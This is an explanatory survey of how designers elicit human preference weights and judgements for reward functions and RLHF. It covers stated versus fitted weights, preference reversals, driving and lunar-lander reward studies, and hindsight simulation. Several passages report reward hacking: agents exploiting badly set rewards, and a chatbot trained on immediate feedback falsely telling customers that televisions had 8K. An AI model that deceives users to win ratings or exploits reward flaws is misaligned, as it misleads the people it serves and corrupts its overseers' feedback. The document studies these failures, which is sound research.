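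Even an index of 0.62 may not be good enough. Monat gives the example of a car buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the shortlist are within $200 of one another. If the worst car on each feature scores 0 and the best scores 10, that $200 becomes a ten-point difference. The cheapest car wins, although it beats neither of the others on anything else. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to about 18%, and the most expensive car would win easily. With the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, price still has about 51% of the weight and the cheapest car wins by 5.07 points to 4.94.

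Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people who ignore ranges may not be making a mistake, because they already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance and see no reason to change their weights when the options change slightly. Six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, which Monat describes, fit this idea. Participants ignored ranges in five of them. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew.

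Monat therefore proposes keeping the importance weights and changing the scales, so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best values in the decision maker's experience, regardless of which options are on the shortlist. But in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments, weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Designers who want to use an overseer's own range should at least ask the overseer what it is.

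### People who knew how they had chosen

More recent experiments found much better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 Americans for each of three experiments. Each participant chose 100 times between two rental homes or two films that differed on nine features, then rated how much they had cared about each feature. The average correlation between these ratings and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes and 0.57 in the one on films.

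Morris and colleagues allowed for the shortcuts people take, such as going by a single feature or giving every feature they consider the same weight. Only 40% of participants used graded weights on several features and added up the results. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which Morris and colleagues think made people look less self-aware than they were.

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, so they could score well just by naming it. Excluding them lowered the correlations for homes slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less good at reporting which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified them correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

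Participants could have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making, as an outsider might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their choices that the choices alone don't reveal. The participants' accuracy surprised decision scientists. When the researchers asked 147 of them to predict the participants' correlation for homes, the average prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, made by three people.

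People can overrate minor features, as older research found, and still report weights that correlate highly with their true ones. Suppose someone's true weights on three features are 60, 30 and 10, and they report 40, 32.5 and 27.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the least important feature now counts for almost three times as much as it should. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between stated and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, so the weights people stated for homes were fairly close in size as well as in order.

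Participants reported their weights under favourable conditions. They saw every feature in a table, were told to notice how they were choosing, and gave their weights right after making 100 choices, which had shown them the range of each feature. An overseer filling in a form about delivery priorities has none of these advantages. A designer could provide some of them by asking for weights only after the overseer has compared a few dozen trips. Even then, the weights would describe how the overseer compared trips in a table, and Morris and colleagues caution that people may weigh the same features differently in real life.

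### Stated weights that predict purchases

Companies can learn how much customers value a product's features in two ways. In conjoint analysis, customers judge whole products and an analyst infers the weights. In the cheaper "self-explicated" approach, customers say directly how much they like each version of a feature and how important the feature is. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, write that conjoint analysis owes much of its popularity to a belief that it is more valid. They report that empirical comparisons have frequently failed to find this advantage, and question whether companies should keep paying for conjoint analysis.

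Combining the approaches often works better than either alone. In a large national survey from 1993, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* found that models using several kinds of question consistently predicted choices better than models using one. Marketing researchers have also improved the direct questions. In one version, customers rank the features and then divide points between selected pairs, so they state their weights partly by making comparisons. For digital cameras with 12 features and laptops with 14, the resulting weights predicted held-out choices substantially better than an adaptive form of conjoint analysis did.

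In *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010) asked people to write instructions, in their own words, for an agent who would pick a product for them. Participants had a chance of receiving a product chosen by their rules, so they had a reason to state them carefully. The instructions predicted which mobile phones people would consider about as well as established models that inferred the rules from people's responses to sample phones. Free text can express conditions such as "nothing without a keyboard", which a weighted sum handles badly.

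Stated weights may predict purchases well partly because many purchases are easy to predict. If one laptop is faster, lighter and only slightly more expensive than another, very different weights lead to the same choice. Monat makes a similar point about decision analysis, where poorly adjusted weights often don't change the final choice. This is less reassuring for a reward function, because training pushes a system towards whatever scores highest. The system may end up at unusual combinations of features, such as very fast trips at extremely high prices, where errors in the weights matter most. None of these marketing studies trained a system on the weights.

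### Swing weights and choices that disagree

Swing weighting ought to help people state their weights, since it tells them the ranges. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, compared it with a choice task by asking 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about glucose monitors that differed on seven features. In the choice task, each person repeatedly picked between two described devices, then said whether they would prefer their pick to an ordinary finger-prick test. In the swing-weighting task, they ranked the seven improvements from a feature's worst level to its best. The top-ranked improvement received 100 points, and participants gave each of the others up to 100.

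Both methods ranked monthly cost first and precision second. But the most important feature mattered 14.9 times as much as the least important according to the choices, and only 1.4 times as much according to the swing weights.

Monthly costs ranged from €25 to €250, so the average swing weights for an alarm (0.12) and for cost (0.17) imply that an alarm is worth about €159 a month. The weights inferred from choices imply about €19.

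Averaging accounts for some of this. Whichello and colleagues also turned each person's ranking into weights with a standard formula, which gives the top-ranked of seven features about 18 times the weight of the last. No individual's weights could be flat under this formula, but the average weights still differed by a factor of only 1.5. People must have ranked the features in very different orders, whether because they wanted different things or because some of them ranked carelessly. The points had a different problem, because participants could give one feature a high score without lowering another's, and over 55% of them gave at least two features the same score.

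Participants rated the choice task easier to understand than swing weighting (4.71 against 3.85 out of 6). Whichello and colleagues preferred the choice task, partly because it separated the features more clearly. Clearer separation doesn't show that the weights are accurate, and they didn't test whether either set of weights predicted held-out choices.

*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. Both methods ranked five-year survival as the most important of five features, and the swing weights were again closer to equal. Most patients found both tasks easy. Each patient's two rankings agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a designer who switched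 methods would often get a different order of priorities from the same patient.

### The same options, asked about differently

Judgements of outcomes also have a serious weakness, because they depend on the kind of answer the designer requests. Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

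Researchers call this a preference reversal. No single set of weights can explain it, because the person ranks the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. The usual explanation is that asking for a price in dollars makes people focus more on the dollar amounts and less on the odds. In a research report, the psychologist Amos Tversky described extensive evidence that logically equivalent questions get systematically different answers. This led him to a "constructive" view of preferences, in which people partly work out what they prefer while answering.

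A road safety example is closer to reward design. In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described to participants two programmes for reducing traffic accidents. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme with fewer casualties, so they thought preventing 70 casualties was worth the extra $43 million. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% gave an amount that implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

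Tversky and his co-authors concluded that the weights depend on the task. People choosing between options tend to favour the one that is better on the most important feature, while people matching two options trade the features off more evenly. This is a problem for a designer who asks, "How much longer may a trip take if that saves one parcel from damage?" The question avoids the problems with units and ranges, but it is a matching question. An overseer might answer "30 minutes" and then, when comparing two actual trips, refuse to accept a damaged parcel to save 40 minutes. The stated exchange rate would then look wrong when tested on held-out choices, and the weights inferred from choices would look wrong when tested on held-out matching questions.

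### Repeating the same moral choice

People can also give different answers to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition.

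The researchers analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the operation, and obesity. On three easy pairs, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, which divided participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Given how much individuals varied, two answers by the same person to the same contested pair would differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

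People's answers were less stable when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and used them to score the patients. The closer the two scores on a contested pair, the less stable the answers (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43). Haste explains less and doesn't seem to be the reason, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for instance an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one contested pair.

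The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern even for someone whose weights never change. If two patients' scores differ by 1.8 points, the formula gives an 86% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring one. Someone who changes an answer may therefore have the same values as before.

Boerstler and colleagues think people did change how they decided. They fitted a separate model to each session, and two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. When they did the same for simulated people who always followed a fixed list of rules, the models agreed on about 88%. But the simulated people never chose inconsistently in close calls. Models of a real person who had constant weights but did so would also agree less than 88% of the time, so the comparison can't distinguish changing values from ordinary noise.

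They also found that models of different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, which suggests that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. The real difference is probably larger, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models compared within one person used a single session each and so were noisier.

The participants had no stake in the decisions, and Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. The study also didn't ask anyone to state weights, so it can't show whether stated weights would have been more stable.

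Unstable choices limit how accurate any method can appear. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, even predictions from perfect weights will be wrong 14% of the time. Designers can't solve this by asking only easy questions, because the answers reveal little about the weights. Every overseer prefers a trip that is faster, cheaper and safer for the parcel, whether they value a minute at 20 cents or 2 euros. Only close calls can distinguish between those values, and people change their minds most often on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. They add that some people who change their answers may be indifferent between the two patients, but the choice still matters to the patients.

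## Reward design experiments that compare stated weights with judged behaviour

Designers can also test weights by training a system on them and watching what it does. This is closer to their real problem than predicting purchases or held-out choices, but a trained system may fail either because its weights describe the wrong aim or because they describe the right aim in a way that is hard to learn from.

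### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers who write reward functions usually pick weights, train a system, and adjust the weights when they dislike how it behaves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Eight of the research teams explained how they chose their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error.

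Knox and colleagues tested driving reward functions with a question almost anyone can answer, which is whether it is better for a car to drive halfway to its destination and crash or to stay parked. They could estimate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score.

It's easy to make this mistake. Suppose a reward function gives a delivery van up to 10 points for the distance it covers, subtracts 4 for a crash, and gives 0 for staying parked. A van that crashes halfway scores 5 − 4 = 1, which is better than staying parked. Raising the penalty to 15 corrects the order, since the crash now scores −10. But setting out still scores better on average than staying parked if the van expects to complete more than half of its trips, and few people would accept that risk.

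Knox and colleagues calculated, for each of nine reward functions, the crash rate above which leaving a car parked would earn more reward than driving it. None of these rates was lower than their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, although one of the nine functions came from work on a racing game.

The researchers probably didn't intend these weights to express how bad a crash is. A large crash penalty can teach an unskilled system never to move, so designers have a reason to keep it small. At least 13 of the 19 reward functions also contained hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Weights that people choose partly to help a system learn are poor evidence of what those people value.

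In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how 30 people trained in reinforcement learning set rewards for an agent, the software that learns to act. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

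Only 47% of participants submitted reward values that made the right strategy the best one wherever the food and water were. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These values are sensible for single moments, but training adds up the reward over the whole run, and an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points at nearly every step. That is the best strategy under these values, so the agent never looks for food.

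Booth and colleagues found that 83% of their experts judged how good each moment was, although the agent's objective was to maximise total reward. Only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. A designer who asks overseers to rate moments of a trip instead of whole trips could make the same error, even without asking for weights.

In the same study, one reward function scored 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. Good behaviour after training is therefore evidence about the weights and the algorithm together, which is a reason for caution about every result that follows.

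### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether judgements of behaviour could help people set weights. They used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward function has eight features. Four measure changes in the lander's distance from the pad, its speed, its tilt and the number of legs touching the ground. The other four record side engine use, main engine use, a crash and a safe landing.

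Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried to find weights that matched an expert's preferences rather than their own. One of the paper's authors acted as the expert, watching 148 pairs of video clips and picking the better flight in each. The participants saw 15 of these pairs, chosen at random, along with the expert's picks. Whenever they changed the weights, they could see the total reward each clip would now receive.

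Six of the 11 also saw a score of agreement with the expert, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is the record of one run, such as a single flight.) For each pair, the software checks whether the weights give the higher total to the flight that the expert preferred. It then calculates

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where *P* is the number of pairs on which the weights and the expert agree, *Q* the number on which they disagree, *X*₀ the number that only the weights rate as equal, and *Y*₀ the number that only the expert does. Without ties, weights that match the expert on 13 of 15 pairs score (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Full agreement scores 1 and complete disagreement −1.

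Muslimani and colleagues then trained landers on each participant's final weights and counted how often they came down on the pad.

| Saw the agreement score? | Final agreement with the expert | Landings on the pad | Adjustments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
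| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

Success averaged 63% with the score and 20% without it, and all of the 20% came from one person. The published p-value of 0.042 corresponds to a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test on the same 11 results gives about 0.08. People who saw the score also reported a lower workload, 2.81 against 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7. They still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 49.6 in the other group.

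The score added little information, since everyone could have counted the agreements from the expert's picks and the totals they were shown for the 15 pairs. If the benefit is real, it probably came from sparing people the work of tracking many comparisons at once.

In some cases, the weights show what went wrong. Two participants, one in each group, gave a positive weight to distance from the pad, which rewards the lander for flying away from it. A third gave 20 points for crashing. These three had the lowest agreement scores in the study, and their landers never reached the pad. Agreement with judged flights is thus good at exposing gross errors, such as a wrong sign.

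Above about 0.6, the score was much less informative. The lander landed on every flight with weights that scored 0.62 but on none with weights that scored 0.68. This may be partly because some weights were harder to learn from than others. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and zero weight to everything else. These weights agreed well with the expert (0.73), but they give a lander no guidance until it happens to land safely, and only 17% of its flights succeeded.

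The study tests whether people can translate another person's judgements into numbers, so it can't show how well they state their own weights. The expert also had an aim that anyone can check, unlike an overseer weighing a late parcel against an expensive one.

### Fitting the weights to the same judgements

Muslimani and colleagues also fitted the eight weights directly to all 148 judgements, with no person tuning them. They compared two losses, which are formulas that measure how badly a set of weights fits the data. The standard loss, cross-entropy, comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Their own loss, Soft-TAC, is a smooth version of the agreement score.

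| How the weights arose | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Practitioners without the agreement score | 20% |
| Practitioners with the agreement score | 63% |
| Fitted to 148 judgements, standard loss | 60% |
| Fitted to 148 judgements, Soft-TAC | 72% |
| The environment's own hand-written reward function | 100% |

The difference between the two losses could easily be chance (p = 0.63, with five training runs each). The results also don't show that fitting beats a practitioner who has the score, even though the software had nearly ten times as many judgements as the participants had watched. Fitting saved the practitioners work, but someone still had to judge 148 pairs of flights.

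Somebody wrote down the best weights in the table, so people can state eight weights that work very well. If these designers worked as most do, though, they had first seen a lander crash a few times.

The two losses differ in how they treat a judgement that contradicts the rest. Under cross-entropy, the penalty for ranking a pair wrongly keeps growing as the gap in reward grows, so one odd judgement can hold down a weight that all the others would raise. Soft-TAC limits this penalty. In a small demonstration with five comparisons, one of them deliberately wrong, the weight rose steadily under Soft-TAC and hardly moved under cross-entropy. Limiting the penalty helps if the odd judgement is a slip, but it also reduces the judgement's influence when it is the only sign of something the features leave out.

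In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, researchers fitted one reward weight, for progress along the track, to 1,429 comparisons between solo drives, which they labelled by lap time. Fitting with Soft-TAC raised the weight from its hand-written default of 1 to about 7, and lap times fell by almost six seconds. Fitting with cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5 and made the cars slower than the default did. Each method had only three training runs, and all the other weights kept the values that people had given them.

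Another test used 118 comparisons to teach the cars to drive aggressively. Both losses reduced the penalty for collisions to roughly zero. Nobody had said that hitting other cars was acceptable, but the comparisons covered only which driving was more aggressive. A designer who infers weights from judgements should read the weights before using them, since an overseer asked directly about collisions might have objected.

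### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. They write a reward function as computer code, receive a report on the system trained with it, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six existing methods of this kind and two new ones on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, with diminishing returns.

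The robots improved over these rounds, but their reward functions didn't come to resemble the ones people had written for the same tasks. Closeness to the human-written version had almost no correlation with performance (−0.08 on one group of tasks and 0.08 on another). Checking whether weights resemble an accepted set is therefore a poor substitute for looking at the behaviour.

The two new methods differ only in how they choose the winner of each round. The first picks the candidate that does best under the human-written reward function. The second uses a model that can interpret images to rate how fully the robot completed the task. They ranked first and second overall, respectively, ahead of all six published methods. However, the final ranking used the benchmarks' own scores, which are closely related to the human-written reward functions, so the first method had an advantage.

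Two of the researchers also watched the robots and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). Nine humanoid robots earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, a problem the reward formula did not capture. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much reward.

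Overseers can judge only what the designer lets them observe, and contact force is hard to see in a video. A robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Software can measure that force, and the robot lost points on a second score meant to represent human preferences. The correlations are also rough because there were only two raters, both involved in the research, and they agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83).

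### Newcomers who could write a reward function

Although trained researchers struggle with four numbers, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found in *Goals vs. Rewards* that people with no training can specify rewards successfully. They showed 15 people short videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car, then asked them to write an instruction that would reproduce what they had seen. In one version, participants listed the facts that should be true at the end (a goal). In the other, they filled in a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true (a reward function).

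In this first study, 47% of the reward functions were correct, but only 18% of the goals were. People often included a temporary fact in the goal, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end of the video. No plan can satisfy such a goal, whereas a reward function can give points for a step along the way. In a second study, with five participants, the researchers animated the videos to show which facts had stopped being true, and 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward functions were correct. In a third study, people gave points only for facts, not for actions, and 67% were correct with both methods.

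Another 15 people did the reverse, reading either a goal or a reward function written as a table of points and choosing which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions. Being able to read weights matters for oversight because a person who can predict what a reward function will cause can object before anyone trains a system on it.

Most people still preferred goals. Writing a reward function took them 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 seconds for a goal, and they reported a higher workload when writing reward functions.

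These tasks were much easier than real reward design. Each had six or seven facts, nothing happened by chance, and participants had already seen the behaviour they were supposed to produce. Many different tables of points would lead to the right sequence of actions, and participants didn't have to decide how many minutes a damaged parcel is worth. Rani and colleagues also counted a reward function as correct if it allowed other behaviour besides the intended one, and without those cases the 47% falls to 38%. Both methods were ways of writing an instruction down, so the study doesn't show whether judging outcomes would have worked better than either.

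### Two models of the same person

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *WeBuildAI*, using people's own values. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes surplus food from shops to other organisations. Sending each donation to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas. The researchers recruited 23 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff, of whom 15 completed every individual session.

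Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of possible recipients, who differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and several other features. The researchers fitted weights to these choices. In a second session, participants assigned points directly to the features, tried their points on a few comparisons, and adjusted them. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted models.

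Finally, each participant saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, and reviewed the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 said the fitted model better represented their beliefs, and five chose the one they had written. Fourteen participants also judged 50 new comparisons. The fitted models predicted 83% of these answers on average, and the written models predicted 78%. The fitted model did better for ten participants and worse for three. For one participant, it predicted 56% of the answers, while the written model predicted 80%.

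This is modest support for inferring weights from choices, but the design favoured that method in two ways. The test used the same kind of question that had trained the fitted models, and for many participants the fitted model was the more recent of the two, so it reflected their later views. Lee and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion from so few people.

Writing the points may also have made the fitted models better. In the first set of choices, one volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When assigning points for size, the volunteer decided that it shouldn't count at all, and then used the new comparisons to check whether that rule held up.

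## Writing outcome questions for human feedback training

The food charity's participants chose between recipients that researchers had summarised in a few numbers. Overseers who help train a chatbot usually compare two pieces of text instead. The designer has to decide what else to show them, what to ask, and whether to ask before or after anyone has acted on the text.

### Advice that reads well

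Comparing two replies fits the statisticians' advice in one respect, since the overseer can read both in full and needs no knowledge of weights. But people often ask a chatbot for advice because they have a decision to make, and good advice leads to a good decision. An overseer who has read only the replies has to predict which one would lead to the better decision.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it, and only the chatbot can see the product details. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of the three met the requirement. A customer who believes this will probably rate the conversation highly, buy a television, and discover at home that it lacks 8K. The honest reply, that none of them has 8K, is disappointing but prevents the mistaken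 purchase.

The customer's answer to "Which reply is better?" therefore depends on both a value and a prediction, as Anna's and Ben's answers to "Van or bike?" did. Anna and Ben based their predictions on their own experience of bicycles, but the customer's prediction comes from the chatbot, so training can raise the rating by making the customer more optimistic, without improving the purchase.

### Reward collected or decisions made

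A designer also has to settle what overseers should judge when a system acts over many steps. In that case they usually compare segments, which are short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment that collects more reward, and the total reward within a segment is its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions. They call this its regret. When every action has a predictable result,

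$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where *V*\* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. A segment made up entirely of best moves has a regret of zero.

Suppose a van in a simple computer game loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point for each coin it picks up, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination, which is 10 moves away. The best it can do is drive straight there and score 40. An overseer compares two segments of three moves each. In one, the van drives towards the destination, and in the other it drives away and picks up two coins.

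| | Towards the destination | Away, collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −1 |
| Moves still needed | 7 | 13 |
| Most reward still available | 43 | 37 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 36 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The detour is 2 points better than the direct route by partial return but 4 points worse by regret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the overseer has a 12% chance of picking the direct route if their preferences follow partial return, and a 98% chance if they follow regret.

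If overseers judge by regret while the software assumes partial return, the software will learn the wrong weights. Because both segments contain three moves and differ only in the coins, the software can fit a preference for the direct route only by giving coins a negative weight.

The two accounts also treat luck differently. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. Someone who judges only by results, and makes no mistakes, will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so the designer can't tell from their choices whether the gamble was a good idea. Someone who judges by regret will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

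Comparisons made by partial return can even fail to show whether the overseer wants the van to finish or keep driving. If a designer adds 2 points to the reward for every move in the delivery game, each plain move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Comparisons between segments of equal length stay the same, but the van now does best by driving around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret always reveal which strategies are best, and that comparisons made by partial return sometimes don't.

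To test whether regret or partial return better describes people's judgements, researchers taught the rules and rewards of a similar delivery game to workers recruited online. After they removed those who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 judgements from 50 people remained. Regret predicted these judgements better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means regret typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing.

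That advantage is small, but it affected the learned rewards. When the researchers split the judgements into small training sets, reward functions fitted with regret led to near-perfect driving more often than those fitted with partial return. With large training sets, both always did. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the judgements specifically to help it.

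Judging regret requires more of the overseer, who must recognise a good decision as well as a good result. The game's players knew the rules and could see the whole map, but an overseer watching software negotiate a contract may have little idea what the best next move was. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the usual training method treats the whole reply as one step, so the two accounts largely agree. The difference matters more for systems that carry out long tasks.

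### Training overseers and rewording the question

Designers usually look for a formula that fits how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to get people to judge the way the formula assumes. They again taught participants the rewards first, so the researchers knew which choice each formula predicted, but this meant participants were applying values they had only just learned.

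The researchers tried three changes. In the first, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it, which a real designer couldn't do without already knowing the reward function. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

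The table shows the share of picks that matched the intended account, first for the comparison group and then for the group that received the change.

| Change | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, judging in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
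| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Training had a large effect on people learning to judge by partial return and a smaller effect on those learning to judge by regret, which many people already seemed to use. Part of the effect may come from wording, because the trained groups also got a new question, such as which path had the highest "score so far". Rewording alone moved people's choices about 10 percentage points towards partial return and made no clear difference for regret.

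These estimates are rough. Apart from the first row, which compares groups of about 40, each group had only nine or ten people. Each person judged about 50 pairs, and the statistical tests treat those judgements as if they were independent. One or two unusual participants could have changed the results considerably.

People who followed the instructions more closely didn't always provide better data. Training people towards regret improved the learned reward functions. In the game where people had trained, training towards partial return made their choices more consistent with that formula, but the resulting reward functions performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what can be learned from partial return. Trainees also agreed less with the partial return rule than with the regret rule, giving them average ratings of 4.2 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

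A new wording can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points collected and the van's final position. By one measure, the question moved people significantly towards regret instead, so designers should test a question on a few overseers before using it on thousands of comparisons.

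The parcel service can ask "Which trip turned out better?" to learn about results and "Which driver made better decisions, given what they knew?" to learn about choices. A driver who took the sensible road and encountered an unforeseeable accident may be rated worse on the first question but better on the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting the two kinds of answer as separate datasets. For example, people can then tell the software that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but that buying the ticket was a mistake.

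### Asking after the consequences are known

Whichever question the designer chooses, the overseer can answer it before seeing the consequences (foresight feedback) or afterwards (hindsight feedback). Waiting for real consequences can be slow, and it would be wrong to let people buy bad televisions or follow bad medical advice just to collect ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a user reads the chatbot's advice and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then rates the conversation.

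They argue that a simulation's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to lie, provided the simulator never sees the chatbot's reply. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one in ten ordinary televisions has 8K resolution, it will make that mistake however the chatbot describes the television, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. With foresight feedback, exaggeration changes the prediction that the rating depends on.

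The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant and course advice. Each shopping case had three products, each with a price and eight features. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying €500 when a €400 product would have been enough scored 0.8. For each type of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and used them to train small Llama models released in 2023 and 2024. As chatbots trained on immediate feedback became more popular with the simulated customers, true utility fell, and in the shopping task it ended below zero. With hindsight feedback, both popularity and true utility rose.

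The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two finished chatbots. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
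|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

A designer who had collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots were equally good, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they did.

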